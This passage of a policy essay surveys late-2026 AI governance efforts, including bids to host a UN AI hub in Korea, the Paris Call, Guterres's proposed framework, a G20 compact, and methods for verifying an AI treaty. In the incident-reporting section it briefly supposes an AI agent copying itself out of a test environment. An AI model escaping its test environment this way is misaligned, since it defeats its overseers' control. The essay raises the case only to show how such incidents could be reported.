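Goyang, near Seoul, emphasises its KINTEX exhibition centre and easy access to Incheon's airport in its bid, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City to Pursue Hosting of UN Global AI Hub*. The city formed a task force to find a site and revise local regulations, Asia Business Daily's *Min Kyungsun's AI Initiative* reported. Uiwang, Gwacheon and Osan had also expressed interest by July. Namyangju entered the competition on 9 December with a ceremony that declared it "Korea's AI capital", according to 이데일리's *'글로벌 AI 허브'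 유치 도전장…남양주시 新 성장동력은 'AI'* (2026). South Chungcheong province also calls itself Korea's AI capital, and its governor visited the similar hub in Rome in August, according to UNDP.

Most of these arguments are about what the hub would do for the city. The agencies will care more about whether their specialists are willing to live there, which favours places with good flights, schools and jobs for partners. Incheon looks strong on those points. Gwangju's data centre is an asset but a weak reason to put the hub there, because engineers can use its processors from anywhere with a fast connection.

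The ministry could learn from the medicines agency's move and ask the agencies' staff where they would be willing to work before it draws up a shortlist. It could also follow the Green Climate Fund's rule for its regional offices and give no weight to extra money from bidders. Otherwise, a city might win by offering free land, and the agencies might only find out later that their staff don't want to move there.

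### The development banks

Five banks joined the May statement: the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration. The African Development Bank did not join, which is odd for a project that promises to help poor countries.

South Korea's finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, wants to connect the Global AI Hub to a second hub for the banks. The UN agencies would identify a need, then develop and test a model, and the banks would pay to expand successful projects. A loan could then help a clinic tool that worked in a WHO trial reach a whole country. This is one of the better ideas in the plan, because many promising pilot projects end when their first grant runs out.

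It would also make fair purchasing more important. A grant-funded trial of a Korean product costs the receiving country little, but a national loan commits its taxpayers to years of repayments. The banks should therefore insist that other suppliers can compete after the trial, and that the government can change supplier without losing its data.

The World Bank already has an AI and Digital Knowledge Center in Songdo, which opened in December 2025 and was operating by the following May, Digital Today reported. The bank could open it without waiting for eight other organisations to agree. In October 2026 the bank also held an AI and digital summit in Seoul, its first outside the United States, with ministers and vice ministers from more than 50 countries. If the larger hub runs late, the Songdo centre could begin some of the work with one or two UN agencies.

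### Hundreds of existing UN projects

The hub's backers want agencies to work together, but the agencies already have many AI projects under way. The UN system reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). By 2026, the UN's database listed more than 785 activities from 55 UN bodies, according to ITU's *AI for Good* (2026).

Some of the growth comes from better reporting. An earlier edition of the inventory listed 226 projects from 40 bodies, an average of fewer than six each, while the 2024 edition listed an average of nearly 14 each from 53 bodies. The numbers are still rough. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence* warns that the earlier edition was not exhaustive, and a project may be anything from a short course to a large forecasting system.

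Someone would have to compare the agencies' tools to find out whether they are duplicating one another, because a large number of projects does not prove it. UN DESA's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024* says that 84 percent of the projects had links to specific UN development goals, but two projects on health may have nothing else in common. If three agencies had each built a system to translate the same languages, for example, a shared one would save money.

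The hub's planned subjects partly overlap with existing programmes. The ITU already has initiatives on AI for health, food systems and natural hazards, and WHO takes part in the health initiative. The ITU's standards database lists more than 870 AI standards and technical documents. In December 2025 the ITU and two other standards organisations issued a statement in Seoul on developing international AI standards, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). New standards from the hub would be hard to justify, but the hub could help governments apply the existing ones.

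The UN already has a group that coordinates its agencies' work on AI. ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* explains that the group dates from October 2020, has more than 50 members and helps them share information. ITU and UNESCO jointly provide its secretariat. The hub's nine agencies do not include UNESCO or the Food and Agriculture Organization, although food is one of the hub's main subjects. If the hub coordinated separately from this larger group, it could easily add another layer of meetings.

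The working group lets its members exchange information but does not give them engineers or computing power. The hub could fill this gap if agencies used it to build things that several of them needed and then closed their own versions. Closing them would be the harder step, because each agency would have to give up a project it controls, along with the project's donor money and staff. If the agencies keep their existing projects and open new ones in South Korea, the hub will add to the number of projects in the UN's inventory.

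## Calls in late 2026 for international oversight, and what verification would need

In November 2026, three leaders called for outsiders to check the companies that build frontier models. President Macron collected signatures for a declaration in Paris on the 9th, António Guterres appealed for a global framework in Barbados on the 23rd, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out plans for a G20 agreement on the 30th. None of them named a new body to do the checking. Their proposals still come closer to oversight than those of WAICO's founders and the backers of the Korean hub, who have not asked for the power to inspect anyone.

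### The Paris Call

About 50 people joined the Paris talks in person or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the call's first-day text, which lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as did four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

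Developers who signed agreed to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". With these conditions, a company could turn an evaluator away and still claim it had kept its commitment.

Other promises are firmer. Developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which market exclusion does not cover. The signers also promised to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and create a shared public repository.

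Canada's copy of the Paris Call lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", but neither explains who would verify what. The signers set no deadlines and pointed to the existing network of AI safety institutes for technical work. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the French group CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks teeth. The complaint is fair, although outsiders will at least be able to see in a year whether the repository exists.

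### Guterres in Bridgetown

Guterres made his appeal at the close of a special summit on AI safety hosted by the UN and Barbados. He asked UN members to start talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year and with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

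The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" and should use the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year is very little time, given that UN members needed almost that long just to agree on the terms of the panel, which has no power over anyone. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to defend the deadline.

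Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She would make this a condition of sale, so it would need a contract rather than a treaty. But a country of fewer than 300,000 people has little bargaining power unless it buys jointly with others. In a video message to the summit, Macron proposed a similar condition on a larger scale, under which companies would have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets.

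### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public must have grounds for confidence that AI does more good than harm. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

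Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

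The G20's large advantage over the Paris group is that both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. In September President Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026), so American consent to outside checks is far from certain.

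Britain has presented itself as an honest broker since September, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain's institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Using this expertise is the quickest way to get competent testers, but it also gives one host a great deal of influence over the tests.

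| | Paris Call | Guterres's framework | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Outside evaluation with conditions | Common approaches and independent evaluation | Independent checks, perhaps inside companies |
| Standard-setting | Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Shared safety measures and standards | Draft standards from the British institute |
| Incident reporting | Alerts among companies and governments | Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Rapid reports from developers |
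| Capacity building | Evaluation methods that more countries can use | Support for every country | Access to the British institute's expertise |
| Checking that states comply | No method | Independent oversight, method open | No method |
| Body | Existing network of institutes | UN panel and Dialogue as a base | G20, with the British institute |
| Deadline | None | Within a year | During 2027 |
| Who is absent | United States, China, Google and Meta on the early lists | No state has yet signed anything | Most small states, which are outside the G20 |

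### What a treaty would have to prove

These leaders mostly use "verification" to mean an expert examining a model that its developer has agreed to show. Verifying a treaty between rivals would also require establishing that nobody is hiding another model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted a framework from the IAEA and interviewed 18 experts. They divide the problem into four claims that a state would have to prove:

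1. Its declared models and their outputs came from the declared code and data.
2. Those models have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing score on a test for weapons knowledge.
3. Its known data centres have done no other large-scale AI work.
4. It has no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it could use for violations.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a false record but only a 30 percent chance of finding a secret data centre, the state will build a secret data centre, and the whole system will have only a 30 percent chance of detecting the cheating.

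Baker and colleagues cover only computing work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. For work on that scale, the same methods could support different kinds of rules. States could check that a developer had tested a model before wide release, or had stopped training one that failed. A poorer country that had been promised access to a particular model could check that the answers it received came from that model and not from a cheaper substitute.

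### Counting chips

Verification would first need a register of advanced chips. Governments could require a record of each sale, and inspectors could compare the records with what they find in data centres.

Suppose a country has bought 500,000 chips and scrapped 20,000, and inspectors count 474,000. The 6,000 missing chips are about 1 percent of the total, and clerical errors and spare parts could easily explain the gap. But 6,000 chips are also enough for a large training run, as Baker and colleagues define it. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

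A chip count reveals the size and location of a country's computing capacity but not its models, so it cannot show whether the chips are training a weapons model or recommending films. It also works badly for chips that companies sold before the register began. Satellite images can help locate undeclared sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because they are less reliable than the main methods.

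### Estimating a training run

Many proposed rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training computation. An inspector can estimate that amount from four numbers:

calculations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve, since they spend some of their time waiting for data. Take 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, working at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

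20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ calculations

If a treaty required outside tests above 5 × 10²⁵, this run would need them. But if the developer claimed a utilisation of 30 percent, the estimate would fall to 4.7 × 10²⁵ and the model would be exempt. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not check the developer's figure. Power meters might help, because busy chips draw more electricity. But inspectors would also need to know how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should take, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

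Cheaper training causes a slower and more serious failure. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and that chips get no faster:

| Years after the treaty | Calculations for the same capability | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,700 |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 2,200 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 740 |

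Within a year, the compute needed to reproduce the capability that worried the negotiators drops below the threshold. By the third year, a developer can do it with fewer than a thousand chips, which is outside the range of the methods that Baker and colleagues studied. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

Governments could base the rule on what a model can do instead of repeatedly lowering the threshold, since a capability rule does not go out of date in the same way. But testers must know a model exists before they can test it, so a computation threshold works best for noticing the newest and largest models early. This gives time to prepare for a capability but does not permanently prevent its spread.

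### Checking what the chips did

A developer can keep a record of a training run that includes the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. An inspector then picks stretches of the run at random, repeats them on a small computer cluster that both sides have physically secured, and checks whether the results match the record. These spot checks are more likely to detect extensive falsification than small changes. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the record and the inspector repeats 50 stretches, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. If only 0.1 percent is false, the chance is about 5 percent.

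The same calculation on the same kind of chip can give slightly different answers, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that tolerance. A developer might also write code designed to pass when inspectors repeat only part of a run. Even a perfect record of one run would not reveal a second run that the developer left out, so inspectors would need to add up all the declared work and compare it with sensor readings for the whole site.

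Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. A network tap, a device attached to the cables, could record this traffic and check whether it matches the declared work. Both sides would first inspect the device, since each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres.

**On-chip mechanisms.** Many processors already have "secure boot", which lets them start only approved software, and "confidential computing", which protects data while the chip works on it. A chip with stronger versions of these features could keep a signed log of its own activity. If both sides trusted the chip, this method would leave less room for error than any other. But a Chinese buyer might fear that the American designer had added a back door, and American inspectors might fear that the buyer had altered the chip during the years it owned it. Baker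 and colleagues suggest scanning samples of chips and comparing their physical layout with the published design, but nobody yet has a dependable way to do this.

A secret training run needs engineers, electricians and managers, and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 87 percent. With 20 carefully chosen people, it falls to about 18 percent. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions in their accounts.

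Governments in the Paris group promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which are useful if a company breaks the rules. An employee who reports cheating by their own government needs a channel outside the country and probably somewhere safe to live.

Apart from the first row, the ratings below follow Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Could detect | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
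| Chip register and site visits | Missing chips and undeclared equipment | Size and location of capacity | Possible with existing technology |
| Sensors and repeated training records | False records and unexplained work at known sites | Code, data and models, if the shared cluster is insecure | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Work that does not match the declaration | Data passing between chips | Needs new devices; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
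| On-chip mechanisms | Nearly any use of the chip | Nearly everything, if security fails | Basic features are common; secure versions need research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything staff know, including hidden sites | Whatever staff disclose | Nearly ready; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Whatever the agencies obtain | In use; outsiders cannot easily confirm the findings |

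Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would therefore rely mainly on chip counts, informants and spies. These might be enough to expose a very large secret project, but they would not give a nervous government much confidence that its rival had tested a model properly.

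### Reporting an incident

Reporting is easier to start than inspection, and all three initiatives ask for it. The Paris signers want timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on other warning signs of serious harm. An AI control incident might be an agent copying itself out of a test environment. Guterres would also include near misses.

The British work and pensions ministry suffered a cyberattack in late November, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. In such a case, no single organisation has all the information. The ministry knows what the attackers broke, while the company that runs the AI model may have a record of what they asked it to do. If they used a model that anyone can download, there may be no such record. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted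 attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, so governments have many cases on which to practise investigating.

None of the three initiatives sets a time limit for reporting incidents. Britain's planned cybersecurity law would give essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Under the WHO's rules, a government must report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

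An incident-reporting system for AI could combine these ideas. A company would alert its government within a day and send a full account within two weeks, and the government would pass serious alerts to a contact point in every other member state. For the escaped agent, the first alert would describe the kind of model, how it got out and whether copies were still running. It would leave out the model's weights and, until developers had fixed the flaw, any details that would let others exploit it. Other companies that used the same test software could check their own systems the same day.

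No international body is responsible for receiving such alerts. The Paris signers agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The network of safety institutes already connects ten members, but China isn't one of them, and an alert about an escaped agent would be of limited use if it didn't reach China. A small UN office could keep the list of contacts and forward messages without any power to investigate.

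Companies might still keep quiet to avoid lawsuits. Aviation authorities have encouraged pilots to admit mistakes by offering confidential reporting and some protection from punishment. The same offer could work for companies reporting near misses, but it would be wrong to extend it to a company that had caused real damage and hoped to avoid paying for it.

### Sovereignty, secrets and cost

A government may refuse to let foreigners into its data centres, so supporters of inspection have to show what it would gain. American companies would have to admit foreign inspectors, but American inspectors could also examine Chinese data centres. Whether that trade is worthwhile for the United States depends on how much its government worries about Chinese activity it cannot observe. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near-miss crisis could quickly change that judgement,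 as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons. If so, research on verification has to be done before such an event, because methods that take years to develop could not be ready for negotiations in the month after it.

Sovereignty can also be an argument for oversight, as it is in Mottley's call for a kill switch. A state with no AI developers of its own gives up almost nothing by supporting inspections, and it currently has no say over systems that could damage its banks and hospitals.

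Leaks are a more practical worry. A frontier model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and a device that can read all the traffic in a data centre would be an attractive target for spies. The usual answer is to have the shared cluster tell inspectors only "match" or "no match" and then erase the data. This is sound in principle, but secrecy would then depend entirely on the cluster's security. Companies are cautious even with evaluators they have invited. The MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about its use of AI for safety.

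Some cheating would succeed under any of these schemes. A state could stay below the size limit, spread chips over many small sites or recruit only loyal staff. Inspectors can still make a secret programme slower, smaller and more expensive than an open one, and overlapping methods catch more violations. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

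The running costs of verification look bearable, since repeating 1 percent of a billion-dollar training run would cost something like $10 million. New sensors, secured clusters and replacement chips would cost far more, and a treaty would have to settle who paid for them. Baker and colleagues point to a possible saving, since the United States might be able to relax its bans on chip exports if it could check how foreign buyers used the chips. That would be worth a lot to American chipmakers and give excluded countries a reason to accept inspectors.

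Oversight could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A firm with thousands of employees can afford a compliance department, and several leading developers signed the Paris Call alongside governments whose standards they may help to write. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. Partly for that reason, they limit their methods to large-scale work, which protects small firms for now. If governments later extend the rules to small firms, they could pay for those firms' tests and publish the test software, which would cost much less than inspecting data centres.
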